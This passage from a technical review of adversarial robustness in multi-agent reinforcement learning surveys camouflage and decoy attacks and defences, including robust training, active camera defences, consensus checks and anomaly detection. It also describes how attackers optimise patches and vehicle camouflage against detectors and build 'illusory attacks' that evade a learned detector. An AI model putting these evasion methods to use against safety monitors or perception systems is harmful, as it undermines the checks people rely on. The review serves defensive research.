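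On average, RSC-SAC scored 0.91 in the changed tasks and 0.98 in the unchanged ones, so it lost about 2 per cent of performance under ordinary conditions. It also learned more slowly. The alternating training of Zhang and colleagues averaged 0.39 in the changed tasks, no better than ordinary SAC at 0.40. This comparison is the most relevant to camouflage because it shows that an agent trained to withstand small false readings can still depend just as much on a misleading cue.

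RSC-SAC worked well when the program altered between 20 and 70 per cent of the examples. At 1 per cent it gave no protection, and above 80 per cent the agent became so cautious that it did badly everywhere. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that changing a feature can also break a real causal link.

These experiments involved single agents, with no attacker or decoy. The states were short lists of numbers, so the program could change brightness by changing one entry. In a camera image, an object's colour is spread across many pixels, so swapping one pixel would not change it. Ding and colleagues suggest that models that can separate such features could extend the method to images.

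The method may also fail if two features always appear together, as colour and shape do on the coins. The penalty on links favours using only one of them, but it doesn't favour the right one over the other.

### Which kinds of robustness carry over

No defence has been tested against every kind of attack, so it matters whether success against one kind predicts success against another. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The group, which included several of the researchers behind the belief-based team defence, tested cooperative teams on 18 tasks in four settings: robot hands, groups of quadrotor drones, traffic signals and voltage control in power grids.

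The study reports 82,620 experiments. There were 5 training runs for each combination of 18 tasks and 34 versions of the training settings, which makes 3,060 runs, and each was evaluated 27 times. One evaluation measured ordinary performance. The other 26 measured how well the team coped with each of 13 disturbances and how well it recovered afterwards.

Six disturbances altered observations, six altered actions, and one changed physical properties of the environment, such as mass. The alterations to observations and actions ranged from random noise to learned attacks. They were either small and applied to every agent, or twice as large and applied to one agent.

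Teams that coped well with one disturbance of observations also tended to cope with others of that kind. The correlations were significantly weaker between disturbances of observations, actions and the environment, and were also weaker between disturbances of one agent and of the whole team. Li and colleagues call these kinds of robustness "uncorrelated", but their statistical tests show only that the correlations were lower, not that they were zero. Still, a team's success against falsified actions is poor evidence that it can cope with false appearances.

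None of the 13 disturbances was a decoy or a disguised agent. The study tested small disturbances of the whole team and larger disturbances of a single member, but camouflage can make a large change to what every agent observes, so neither is a good substitute for testing camouflage.

Under mild disturbances, the teams with the best ordinary performance were usually also the most robust, but this link weakened steadily as the disturbances did more damage. A disguise that cuts a team's reward by more than half, as in all three of Lu and colleagues' games, would count as severe, so good ordinary performance may offer little protection against it.

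Li and colleagues also found that *parameter sharing*, where all agents use the same network, often reduced both ordinary performance and robustness, though it helped when the agents had similar roles. Whether agents share parameters may matter more than usual for camouflage, because agents with the same network and the same view make the same mistake. Separately trained agents might not all be fooled by the same disguise, although they could still learn the same spurious cue from similar experience.

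Choosing better training settings for each task improved ordinary performance by an average of 53 per cent and robustness by 35 per cent, without any defence. Applying the same settings to ERNIE, an existing robust training method, raised its robustness by 66 per cent. The researchers chose the settings using the same kinds of scores they reported, so selection may account for part of these gains. Even so, a new defence needs to be compared with a well-tuned team trained without a defence, or its apparent benefit may come from better settings.

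## Training agents to look again before they act

The training methods described so far prepare an agent to act sensibly on a first look that may be misleading, but an agent can also look again. *Inspection* is any action an agent takes to learn more about an object or another agent before acting on its appearance, such as driving around it or scanning it with a different sensor. Inspections take time or energy, so an agent that inspects everything wastes effort.

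### When a second look pays

The following calculation is an illustration. An agent meets an object that is either genuine or a decoy. Approaching a genuine object earns a gain G, and approaching a decoy costs a loss L. The probability of a decoy is q. An inspection costs c and always reveals the truth. The agent's expected reward is then:

- **Approach without looking:** (1 − q)G − qL
- **Walk away:** 0
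- **Inspect, then approach only if the object is genuine:** (1 − q)G − c

Inspecting is better than approaching blindly if c is less than qL, the loss it avoids. It is better than walking away if c is less than (1 − q)G, the gain it makes possible. Inspection is therefore worth its cost when

c < the smaller of qL and (1 − q)G.

With G = 10 and L = 30, the limits are:

| Share of decoys, q | Reward for approaching blindly | qL | (1 − q)G | Highest cost worth paying |
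|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.3 | −2 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.9 | −26 | 27 | 1 | 1 |

Inspection helps most when a quarter of the objects are decoys, because approaching and walking away are then equally good options for an agent that hasn't inspected the object.

The first row shows why ordinary training doesn't produce careful agents. If there are no decoys in training, every inspection reduces the reward by c and never changes a decision, so the agent learns not to inspect. If decoys then make up 10 per cent of the objects it meets after training, inspecting would raise its average reward from 6 to 8, even with a penalty of 1 point per inspection, but the agent no longer does it.

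Designers therefore have to include enough decoys in training. If an inspection lowers the agent's score by 1 point and being fooled by a decoy lowers it by 30, inspecting objects improves the expected score only when more than one object in 30 is a decoy. A designer who fears rarer attacks could make decoys more common in training than in real use, but if attacks are as rare as expected, the agent would lose more points to inspections than it would avoid losing to decoys.

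### Patterns that work from many viewpoints

For an agent with a camera, the simplest inspection is to look from another angle. Attackers can prepare for this by computing an adversarial patch that works from many camera positions. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, state the attacker's problem as

choose the patch p that maximises the average, over camera positions s, of Loss( f( A(p, o, s) ), y ).

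Here o is the picture taken from position s, and A adds the patch to it in the right perspective. The vision network f makes a prediction from the patched picture, and the loss measures how far that prediction is from the correct label y. To solve the problem, a program renders the scene from a sample of positions and calculates how a small change to each part of the patch would affect the average loss. It changes the patch accordingly and repeats these steps. Yang and colleagues used 150 repetitions in their face-recognition attacks.

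The same formula describes an attack on a team, because averaging over positions also averages over victims who look from different positions. A patch computed to fool one moving camera can therefore be used against several victims. The attacker faces the same trade-off as in the lemma of Lu and colleagues, but maximises a network's error rather than the reward the team loses.

In *Unnoticed Yet Effective*, Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026) computed camouflage patterns to be painted on all the visible surfaces of a vehicle. Their method starts with a pattern that resembles the surrounding streets, then alters it to draw a vision network's attention from the vehicle to the background. A second network, trained on ratings by the language model GPT-4o, estimates how natural the result would look to people, and the method uses this estimate to keep the pattern inconspicuous.

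They tested the patterns on images from CARLA, a driving simulator, using four object-detection networks. The scores are average precision, which is 1 for a detector that finds every object without false alarms.

| Detector | Original vehicle | Street pattern only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.479 | 0.247 | 0.137 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.556 | 0.452 | 0.218 |
| Co-DETR | 0.596 | 0.540 | 0.277 |
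| GroundingDINO | 0.606 | 0.341 | 0.120 |

The full pattern more than halved every detector's score, although Xie and colleagues had computed it against a different network. The two constraints that keep the pattern natural weaken the attack. Without them, YOLOv8's score fell to 0.124 instead of 0.218, but the vehicle looked much stranger.

The camouflage worked less well on a physical object. Xie and colleagues printed the patterns on paper, attached them to a toy truck and photographed it from several sides. GroundingDINO's score fell from 0.922 to 0.802, but YOLOv8's rose from 0.739 to 0.838, so the camouflage made the truck easier for that detector to find. The results are good evidence that one pattern can fool several networks from many angles in a simulator, but weak evidence that it would work on a real vehicle.

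How much a second look helps a defender depends on how much of the object the pattern covers. An agent that drives around a car with a patch on its door soon sees a side without a patch, but if the attacker has painted the whole car, the agent sees only more of the pattern.

### A camera that learns where to look

In *Embodied Active Defense*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a vision system, EAD, to move its camera so that a patch could not mislead it for long. Yang and colleagues followed it with REIN-EAD. *Embodied* means that the system can act in the scene it observes. The survey *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (2025) contrasts this active approach with passive defences, which process whatever picture they receive.

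Both systems have two parts. The *perception model* combines the current view oₜ with a summary bₜ₋₁ of the earlier views, then produces a prediction and an updated summary:

(predictionₜ, bₜ) = f(oₜ, bₜ₋₁).

The *policy* uses bₜ to choose how far to turn the camera horizontally and vertically. The camera captures the next view from its new position, and the cycle repeats. The first prediction may be wrong, but later views can correct it because the model doesn't judge each picture separately.

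EAD takes four steps. Wu and colleagues trained it with a renderer that lets a program calculate how a small turn of the camera would change the picture, and hence the prediction error. This let them train the camera policy by gradient descent, without reinforcement learning. They show that, with unlimited data and a large enough network, a version of this training produces a *greedy* policy, which always picks the view that most reduces uncertainty at the next step. According to Yang and colleagues, a greedy camera often returns to views it has already seen.

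REIN-EAD takes 16 steps and learns by trial and error, using the algorithm PPO. After each turn, the camera policy receives

reward = previous error − γ × new error,

where γ is the usual discount. Most terms cancel when the program adds up the discounted rewards, which leaves the first error minus a discounted final error. Suppose the error goes from 2.0 to 2.3 and then to 0.5. Ignoring the discount, the rewards are −0.3 and 1.8, a total of 1.5. A greedy camera would avoid the first turn because it makes the prediction worse. REIN-EAD can learn to make it because it leads to a much better view.

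REIN-EAD also penalises uncertainty in the final prediction, but only when it trains the perception model. When the researchers rewarded the camera for reducing uncertainty instead of error, the success rate of the strongest ready-made attack on face recognition rose from 7.4 to 11.4 per cent. (The 7.4 figure comes from their main results, because the table for this comparison appears to print it in the wrong column.) Their explanation is that a system can become more certain of a wrong answer.

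Both systems train on data that includes patches, which satisfies the condition that q must be above zero. EAD's training patches contain random noise. For REIN-EAD, the researchers generated patches by attacking its image network once, before training. Preparing roughly 50,000 training examples took about 20 minutes on eight graphics cards. The patches appear in 40 per cent of the training data for faces and vehicles and 80 per cent for other objects.

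The order of training matters too. Yang and colleagues first train the perception model on views from random camera movements, then train the camera policy alongside it. When they trained both from the start, the unreliable early predictions led to erratic camera movements. An agent that learns to inspect objects is likely to have the same difficulty, since inspecting takes time and brings no benefit until the agent has learned to act on the result.

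### Tests on faces

In the face-recognition test, the system must decide whether two pictures show the same person. Attackers add a patch, such as patterned glasses, that covers 8 per cent of the image. In an *impersonation* attack they want the system to mistake one person for another, and in a *dodging* attack they want it to fail to recognise the person. The researchers tested both attacks on 100 pairs of people rendered in 3D.

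The strongest ready-made attack, 3DAdv, computes patches that work from up to 15 degrees either side of the front. An *adaptive* attack is one that the attacker designs with the defence in mind. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, with impersonation first and dodging second. The last column shows the worst result Yang and colleagues report for each defence.

| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | 3DAdv | Worst case |
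|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 89 / 98 | 100 / 100 |
| PatchZero, which finds and blanks out patches | 85.9% | 27 / 20 | 99 / 98 |
| DOA, which trains on attacked images | 79.6% | 90 / 96 | 97 / 96 |
| EAD | 90.5% | 7 / 14 | 9 / 22 |
| REIN-EAD | 89.0% | 7 / 14 | 7 / 14 |

Passive defences did especially badly once the attacker took them into account. After training on another kind of patch, PatchZero stopped most of the 3DAdv patches but almost none of the adaptive ones. In dodging attacks, a related method, SAC, often covered the eyes or nose along with the patch, so the system could no longer recognise the person.

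The two active defences, EAD and REIN-EAD, performed equally well against 3DAdv. REIN-EAD did better mainly against adaptive dodging attacks, which succeeded 14 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent against EAD. With only 100 pairs, differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

Yang and colleagues limited how far the camera could turn so that it couldn't avoid the patch by turning until it was out of view. This limit makes the test harder and more informative about the perception model. A robot that met a suspicious object would have no such limit, and its best response might be to move until the patch is out of sight.

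### What moving at random achieves

Wu and colleagues separated the benefit of extra views from the benefit of choosing them well. The next table gives success rates for impersonation attacks, including results for REIN-EAD that Yang and colleagues added later. The MIM attack is not designed to handle changes of viewpoint.

| System | MIM | 3DAdv | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recognition, random camera movements | 4.2% | 76.8% | 76.8% |
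| Perception model with memory, random movements | 18.1% | 30.8% | 31.1% |
| The same with a learned camera policy | 3.1% | 11.3% | 15.6% |
| Full EAD, with random patches in training | 4.1% | 7.2% | 8.3% |
| Full REIN-EAD | 2.1% | 7.4% | 4.2% |

Against MIM, an ordinary network that combines several random views does as well as EAD. MIM's patches stop working when the camera moves, so any movement is enough to defeat them. Random views fail against 3DAdv because its patches still work after small turns. EAD's memory and learned policy both make a large difference against this attack.

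The extra views are also why EAD recognises ordinary faces slightly better than the undefended network. Choosing the movements at random gives almost the same accuracy on these faces, 90.4 per cent compared with EAD's 90.5.

### Tests on objects and vehicles

Yang and colleagues tested REIN-EAD on 1,192 scanned objects in 176 categories, with patches covering 20 per cent of the area around each object as seen from the front. An attack computed for many viewpoints succeeded 96 per cent of the time without a defence, 8 per cent against PatchZero, which was trained on a similar attack, and 4 per cent against REIN-EAD. The gap between the two defences was much wider under the adaptive attack, which succeeded 81 per cent of the time against PatchZero and 29 per cent against REIN-EAD.

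In this test, the camera could turn up to 90 degrees to either side and look down from above. A patch on the front of an object is hardly visible from the side or above, so part of REIN-EAD's success may come from moving the patch out of view. But the system persistently classified a green doll as broccoli when a patch covered the doll's face, and it stayed uncertain about a partly eaten apple with a patch on it.

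The vehicle tests took place in CARLA, with a patch on the side of each vehicle. They included AdvCaT, a mosaic that uses colours from the surroundings to make a vehicle harder to detect.

| Defence | Average precision, no attack | Noise-like patch (EoT) | AdvCaT mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| PatchZero, trained on attack patches | 80.9% | 76.1% | 40.5% |
| REIN-EAD | 83.2% | 82.8% | 82.9% |

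PatchZero recognised the noise-like patch but not the mosaic. REIN-EAD's performance barely dropped with either, which suggests it doesn't need to recognise the pattern as an attack. However, the test used the same 41 vehicle models as training, in different places, so it doesn't show how well the system would detect an unfamiliar vehicle. The mosaic also covered only a quarter of the area around the vehicle in the initial view. A vehicle painted all over, as in Xie and colleagues' work, would be a harder test.

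### The claimed 95 per cent reduction

Both papers claim that their defence reduces attack success by 95 per cent. The claim is accurate for ready-made attacks in which the attacker knows the image network but ignores the defence. Averaged over the four such attacks on faces, EAD's reduction is 95 per cent for impersonation and 96 per cent for dodging. REIN-EAD's reduction is between 94 and 97 per cent for faces and objects.

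The reduction in attack success is smaller under other conditions. Adaptive dodging attacks on EAD succeeded 22 per cent of the time, a reduction of 78 per cent, and REIN-EAD reduced the success of the adaptive attack on objects by 71 per cent. When 3DAdv's patches covered 12 per cent of the image instead of 8, dodging succeeded against REIN-EAD 34 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent without a defence.

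The claim also doesn't match EAD's results on street scenes. Wu and colleagues placed patches on billboards in 360 simulated scenes and measured how well a detector found the objects. The detector scored 46.6 without an attack and between 30.6 and 34.2 under attack. EAD raised the attacked scores to about 39.4, recovering roughly half of the loss.

The adaptive attacks may not have been the strongest possible. The most direct attack would calculate how each part of the patch affects the final prediction through every view and camera movement. The researchers managed this for the four steps of EAD, where it was less effective than a simpler attack that averages over possible camera movements. Yang and colleagues could not extend it to the 16 steps of REIN-EAD because it needed too much memory. The simpler attack, and separate attacks on the perception model and the camera policy, had little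 success on faces. But KataGo's history shows that a new search for weaknesses can find an attack that defeats a defence that stopped all earlier ones.

A newer defence works during a robot's task instead of before it. *RECLAIM* (Yu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) alters small regions of the camera image and uses the response of the robot's own network to help locate a patch. It then treats the suspicious region and checks it again as the robot's movements change the scene. On one set of tasks, the success rate under attack rose from 0 to 70 per cent without further training. The headline figure of 95 per cent uses a less demanding measure, which counts every task that the robot completed at least once.

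### What the attacker does not control

The camera experiments show that neural networks can learn to collect evidence against a false appearance. However, each experiment involves one camera and no other learner, whereas a camouflage attack here targets a team. The camera's task is to name or locate something, and the correct label determines its reward at every step, whereas an agent that collects treasures would usually learn what an object really is only by approaching it.

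Most importantly, another view must reveal something the attacker has not falsified. In the face test, the patch left 92 per cent of the image unaltered. But a thorough decoy can look the same from every side, and then taking more views or choosing them better does not help.

The inspection rule can take this into account. Suppose an inspection exposes a decoy with probability d, never mistakes a genuine object for a decoy, and leads the agent to approach whatever it doesn't expose. It is worth its cost when

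c < the smaller of qdL and (1 − q)G − q(1 − d)L.

With the earlier numbers and q = 0.3, an inspection that exposes half of the decoys is worth at most 2.5 points, compared with 7 for a perfect one. If d is zero, the agent should not give up any points to inspect. A painted copy of a treasure might still differ from the original in weight, temperature or movement, so a different kind of sensor could help more than many extra pictures.

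EAD and REIN-EAD are trained with no penalty for moving the camera and take a fixed number of steps, so they learn where to look but not whether looking is worthwhile. Yang and colleagues report that processing a face takes 11.5 milliseconds, but this includes only computation, not the time a real camera would need to turn.

In a short game, stopping to inspect can lose an agent more reward than the disguise does. On the nine-square board of Lu and colleagues, the disguise reduces the left-hand agent's reward over two moves from 15 points to 11. If inspecting used up one of those moves, the agent could no longer reach the best square and would earn only 5. Inspection would make sense only if it were quicker than a move, or if enough moves remained for the agent to make up the lost reward by using what it learned.

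### Learning when to pay for information

Research on *costly observations* addresses the missing decision of whether to look again. In Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, an agent chooses both an ordinary action and whether to measure the hidden state of its environment. Measuring reveals that state but may do harm later. They apply this to a digital health programme that decides when to offer help and when to survey its users.

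Gao and colleagues prove that measuring can still increase the best achievable reward and can reduce how much experience the agent needs in order to learn. Delayed harm also matters for camouflage, because a drone that flies close to a suspicious vehicle might identify it correctly but give away its own position.

An agent can also choose what to measure. *To Measure or Not* (2025) applies this to farming, where collecting crop data takes money and time. Its agent can select individual features to measure, whereas agents in earlier studies with deep networks, according to the paper, measured either all of them or none. An agent facing decoys could similarly check only an object's weight if the object's colour is easy to fake. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) lists further methods that alternate between working on a task and taking measurements.

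Existing multi-agent work on paid inspection uses objects that aren't disguised. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), each agent looks after one part of a deteriorating structure and can do nothing, inspect the part, repair it or replace it. The agents try to keep the total cost low. A team facing decoys would have to make a similar decision. No published experiment appears to have trained a team to use paid inspection on disguised objects or agents, although such work could exist under another name.

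Decoys differ from worn parts because the attacker can respond to the inspections. Suppose, again for illustration, that the agent loses 1.5 points for each inspection and 30 whenever a decoy fools it, while the attacker gains 30 for each decoy that succeeds and loses 6 for each one it places. If the agent inspects everything, the attacker stops placing decoys, and inspecting only loses the agent points. If the agent then stops inspecting, the decoys return. Neither side can gain by changing its behaviour when 5 per cent of objects are decoys and the agent inspects 80 per cent of objects at random. An agent trained against a fixed share of decoys would normally learn to inspect always or never, so the attacker has to keep adapting during training.

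A team also has to settle which agent gives up reward to inspect. If five agents are about to approach objects with the same disguise, and either all of the objects are genuine or all are decoys, one shared inspection protects everyone. With q = 0.1, that inspection is worth up to 15 points to the team but only 3 to any single agent. If inspecting lowers the inspector's reward by 5 points and each agent learns only from its own reward, none of them will learn to inspect. A reward shared by all five agents would solve this problem, although each agent would still have to learn when a teammate is already inspecting.

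## Comparing observations over time and between teammates

An inspection takes time or energy, but some checks use only information the team already has. An agent can compare what it sees now with what it saw a moment ago or with what its teammates see.

### Predicting the next observation

To check its observations over time, an agent needs a model of how the world normally changes. The agent uses the model to predict its next observation from the last one and its own action, then measures how much the actual observation differs. One large difference may be noise, so a detector usually adds up the differences over several steps and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit.

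Comparing observations over time could expose some of the disguises that Lu and colleagues calculated for trained agents. On the nine-square board, the attackers stand still but can choose a new appearance at every step. If an attacker seems to be in the top left corner at one step and the top right corner at the next, a victim that remembers the first step has good reason to distrust the second.

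Attackers can avoid such jumps by keeping the same disguise. On the three-position ring, moves succeed with the same probability everywhere, so moves on a ring that always looks rotated by one position appear exactly as they would on an ordinary ring. A victim equally likely to start anywhere could track its apparent position indefinitely without finding a mismatch, and could detect the disguise only from its rewards. With the rewards and probabilities in the conference paper, it would earn at most 2.80 points per move on average under one rotation and 3.50 under the other, compared with at least 8.20 normally. Lu and colleagues did not test this case.

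A painted decoy passes the check for the same reason. It keeps looking like a treasure, as the agent predicted.

### Attacks that stay statistically normal

In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) studied attackers who falsify one agent's observations and want to avoid detection. An *illusory attack* does as much harm as possible while keeping the agent's observations statistically close to normal.

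In the earlier game of treasures and traps, half of the objects are treasures, so an agent that meets 100 objects normally sees about 50 apparent treasures, with a standard deviation of 5. If the attacker makes 40 per cent of the traps look like treasures, the agent sees about 70, which is four standard deviations above normal. If the attacker instead makes every trap look like a treasure and every treasure look like a trap, the count stays at about 50, and the agent approaches only traps without observing anything unusual.

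Franzmeyer and colleagues measure the departure from normal with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. Let τ be everything the agent observes and does in an episode, P₀(τ) its probability without an attack, and P_ν(τ) its probability under the attack ν. The attacker minimises the victim's expected reward subject to

the average of log[ P₀(τ) / P_ν(τ) ] over normal episodes ≤ ε.

In the treasure game, disguising 40 per cent of the traps gives a divergence of 0.087 per object. The divergence adds up to 8.7 over 100 independent objects, so it is harder to stay within a fixed limit ε in a long game. When the divergence is zero, the two distributions are identical and no test of the observations can do better than guessing. The researchers call this a *perfect* illusory attack.

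An attacker that stays undetected can do less harm. In an example from the paper, an agent starts in one of two states, with probabilities of one third and two thirds, and must choose the action that suits its state. An attacker that always shows the wrong state reduces the agent's average reward from 1 to 0, but the rarer state then appears twice as often as it should. A perfect illusory attacker always shows the wrong state when the agent is in the rarer state, and does so half of the time when the agent is in the more common one. Both states then appear with their normal frequencies, and the agent keeps one sixth of its reward.

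The definition leaves out rewards. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that a deployed agent has no independent reward signal, because it must judge its success from the same falsified observations. This is true of many robots, but an agent that picks up a decoy and finds it worthless does have an independent signal, and could use it to notice an attack that counts as undetectable under the definition.

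### What a detector and ten people noticed

Experiments tested the idea on four simulated control tasks, each with one agent. The attackers learned by reinforcement learning, with a penalty whenever a false observation differed from what the previous false observation and the agent's action would normally produce. The penalty's weight increased when the attack became too conspicuous. In effect, the attackers trained against the prediction check described above.

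The perfect attack needed no training. It replaced the first observation with its mirror image, so that a pole leaning slightly left appeared to lean slightly right, and then showed the victim a simulation that continued from the mirrored observation.

The victim had a detector that learned the normal dynamics of its task and was set to raise a false alarm in about 3 per cent of normal episodes. The table shows the victim's average reward, then the share of episodes in which the detector raised an alarm. The ordinary attack is the one learned through Zhang and colleagues' alternating training.

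| Task | No attack | Ordinary attack | Illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 / 3.2% | −1,387 / 100% | −980 / 3.6% | −1,205 / 3.0% |
| CartPole | 500 / 3.2% | 9 / 100% | 11 / 3.7% | 30 / 3.1% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 / 3.1% | −1,644 / 100% | −241 / 0% | 6 / 2.9% |
| Hopper | 958 / 2.8% | −762 / 95.6% | −261 / 1.6% | 679 / 3.1% |

The detector caught almost every ordinary attack, but under illusory attacks it raised the alarm about as often as it did with no attack, or less often. The researchers had tuned ε to the detector's sensitivity in each task, so the result shows that an attacker can evade a known detector. A different detector might catch more of the learned illusory attacks, but not the perfect ones.

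Even so, the detector limited the damage in some tasks. On HalfCheetah, the ordinary attack reduced the victim's reward by about 4,240 points, while the learned illusory attack reduced it by about 2,840. The perfect attack on Hopper reduced the victim's reward by less than a third. On CartPole, however, the attacker could stay hidden and still do almost as much damage.

Detection matters most when robust training fails. With these relatively large changes to the observations, alternating training reduced the ordinary attack's harm only from 87 to 79 per cent of the maximum.

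Ten graduate-level students also watched short videos of Pendulum and CartPole and judged whether each system was the same as in an introductory video. They called 34 per cent of the normal videos suspicious, 32 per cent of those with an illusory attack, and more than 80 per cent of those with either of two ordinary attacks. The contrast is clear despite the small sample. But the task was probably hard, since the students flagged a third of the normal videos, and the CartPole clips were only ten frames long. People who watched for longer might do better.

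All of these attackers could rewrite everything one agent observed, which a camouflage attacker can't do. *Multi-Agent Illusory Attacks and Defenses*, a student project at the University of Oxford, proposes extending the idea to teams and studying how agents could detect such attacks jointly, but it reports no results.

### Accepting teammates who agree

Cars that share what they see can detect objects hidden from any one of them, but a hostile car can send false data. Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Among Us*, developed a defence called ROBOSAC, which accepts data from teammates only if the result roughly agrees with what the car sees for itself:

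1. The car detects objects using only its own laser scanner.
2. It picks a few teammates at random, combines their data with its own, and detects objects again.
3. It measures how well the two sets of detected objects overlap.
4. If the overlap is large enough, it uses the combined result. Otherwise it tries another random group.
5. If it runs out of attempts, it relies on its own scanner.

The number of attempts depends on the share η of teammates that are hostile and the number s that the car wants to use. To find a group without attackers with probability p, it needs at most

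N = ln(1 − p) / ln[ 1 − (1 − η)ˢ ] attempts, rounded up.

With η = 0.2, s = 3 and p = 0.99, this gives seven. The formula is slightly optimistic for a small team. If one of five teammates is hostile, a random group of three excludes the attacker 40 per cent of the time, not the 51 per cent used in the formula.

Li and colleagues tested this case in a simulated traffic scene with six cars and 100 frames. The scores are average precision under the more lenient of their two standards for a correct detection.

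| What the car uses | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Data from all five teammates, none hostile | 81.3% |
| Data from three honest teammates | 78.0% |
| ROBOSAC with up to seven attempts | 77.3% |
| ROBOSAC with one attempt | 69.8% |
| Its own scanner only | 63.5% |
| Data from all five teammates, one hostile, no defence | 39.7% |

A single hostile car made collaboration worse than driving alone, and ROBOSAC's consensus check recovered almost all of the benefit of collaborating. A detector trained to resist one kind of false message scored 75.6 per cent against that kind but 43.2 per cent against another. ROBOSAC, which needs no training on attacks, scored 77.9 and 74.5 per cent against the same two kinds.

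The car can also use its result from the previous frame as the reference, combining comparison between teammates with comparison over time. This version processed about a third more frames per second, but its average precision fell from 77.5 to 75.8 per cent.

ROBOSAC detects false messages because they produce results that conflict with the car's own view. Li and colleagues did not test it on disguised objects. It would probably not help against one that deceives every car, because the car's own result would contain the same error as its teammates' results. If one teammate could see through the disguise from its position, the car might treat that teammate's data as conflicting and discard the only correct report.

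### When one disguise fools the whole team

Voting has the same weakness. As an illustration, suppose five agents vote on whether an object is genuine, and a decoy fools each of them with probability 0.3. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163.

The vote reduces the risk from 30 to about 16 per cent. But if the disguise always fools either all five agents or none, the majority is still wrong 30 per cent of the time.

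Most teams would fall in between. The middle column below assumes that half of all decoys fool either every agent or none, and that the other half fool each agent independently.

| Number of agents | Independent errors | Half of decoys fool all or none | All decoys fool all or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 25.8% | 30% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 23.2% | 30% |
| 15 | 5.0% | 17.5% | 30% |

If agents' errors are independent, a large enough team is almost never wrong. In the middle column, the risk of error can't fall below 15 per cent however many agents vote, because some decoys fool all of them.

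Different kinds of sensors can restore the benefit. If a decoy fooled each sensor independently with probability 0.3, a majority vote among three agents, one with a camera, one with a laser scanner and one with radar, would be wrong 21.6 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for any number of identical cameras with the same view. But a team of three agents with identical cameras and two with laser scanners would still be wrong 30 per cent of the time, because the cameras always form a majority.

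Such a team could treat disagreement as a warning instead of counting votes. Suppose the two scanners also make the same errors, independently of the cameras. A decoy then fools both kinds of sensor only 9 per cent of the time. It fools exactly one kind 42 per cent of the time, in which case the team could inspect the object. The team would also waste some inspections on genuine objects if the sensors sometimes misread them.

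Different viewpoints help in the same way, unless the disguise covers the whole object. Using different sensors doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite physical attacks designed to fool systems that combine several sensors.

### Attacks that make teammates disagree

Comparing agents' observations should work better against the black-box attack of Andam and colleagues, which alters the observations so that a trained network can no longer predict one agent's from the others'.

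Recordings of 1,000 time steps were enough to train an effective attack, whereas previous methods needed millions. Using 100,000 steps worked no better. The 22 tasks involved gathering food, moving shelves in a warehouse and fighting battles in *StarCraft*.

In one food-gathering task, where all the agents had to surround the food together, an episode took 11 per cent longer under the weakest attack and 227 per cent longer under a stronger one. The attack had much less effect when agents could see only the squares next to them, perhaps because the agents shared too little information for the network to predict one view from another. Those episodes lasted at most 23 per cent longer, even under the strongest attack.

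A second version shifts the agents' observations in perpendicular directions without observing the agents. For example, one agent might see a target too far up and to the right while another sees it too far down and to the right. This version often did as much harm as the first in the food and warehouse tasks, but in several battles it did barely more harm than random noise.

The attacker can also use the prediction network to choose which agents to target. When the attacker could reach only part of the team, targeting the agents whose observations were easiest to predict reduced the team's reward by 6 to 12 percentage points more on average than targeting agents at random, depending on the type of task. The largest additional loss was more than 57 percentage points.

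A defender could train the same kind of network on attack-free observations and raise an alarm when its predictions fail. Andam and colleagues did not test this or any other defence, and left detectability to future work. The check would work poorly against camouflage, because views that contain the same false object can still be predicted from one another.

Comparing observations between teammates could still reduce the harm from per-agent attacks. To avoid setting off an alarm, the attacker might have to show all the agents the same false picture, much as camouflage does. Judging by the small games that Lu and colleagues studied, this restriction would weaken the attack only a little in some games and a lot in others.

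### Finding a compromised teammate

An agent can also compare how its teammates behave. The belief-based defence for cooperative teams does this by updating a probability that each teammate is hostile. *BARD-MARL* (2026) instead looks for agents that behave unusually. It is designed for teams of traffic-signal controllers that exchange messages, where some controllers may be faulty or malicious.

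The method analyses recordings of a trained team operating. For each agent, it combines a trust score with features of the agent's policy and statistics from a neural network that compresses the data. The Isolation Forest algorithm then repeatedly splits the agents at random according to these values. An agent that can be separated from all the others in a few splits receives a high anomaly score.

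The result is a ranking, and one agent will come top even if none is compromised. The defender therefore needs a threshold that accounts for the size of the team. Suppose a detector gives a false alarm for 3 per cent of honest agents per episode, the rate Franzmeyer and colleagues aimed for with their single agent. In a team of 20 honest agents, it would flag at least one in 46 per cent of episodes if the alarms were independent. If the team excluded every flagged agent, it could soon lose more from false alarms than from an occasional attack.

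Camouflage also makes unusual behaviour harder to interpret. If a decoy fools the whole team, all the agents approach it and none stands out. If one agent sees the decoy from a better angle and isn't fooled, that agent stands out even though it is right. An agent misled by a disguise may also behave exactly like a hostile one, although it would be reliable again once the disguise was gone.

*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) considers a team with one central policy and an unknown, fixed group of compromised agents, which see the team's planned actions and can replace their own. The learner looks for a policy that does well despite these replacements, without identifying the compromised agents or the actions actually taken, so it cannot falsely suspect an honest agent. But the method protects against agents carrying out the wrong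 actions, whereas under camouflage every agent correctly carries out a plan based on a false appearance.
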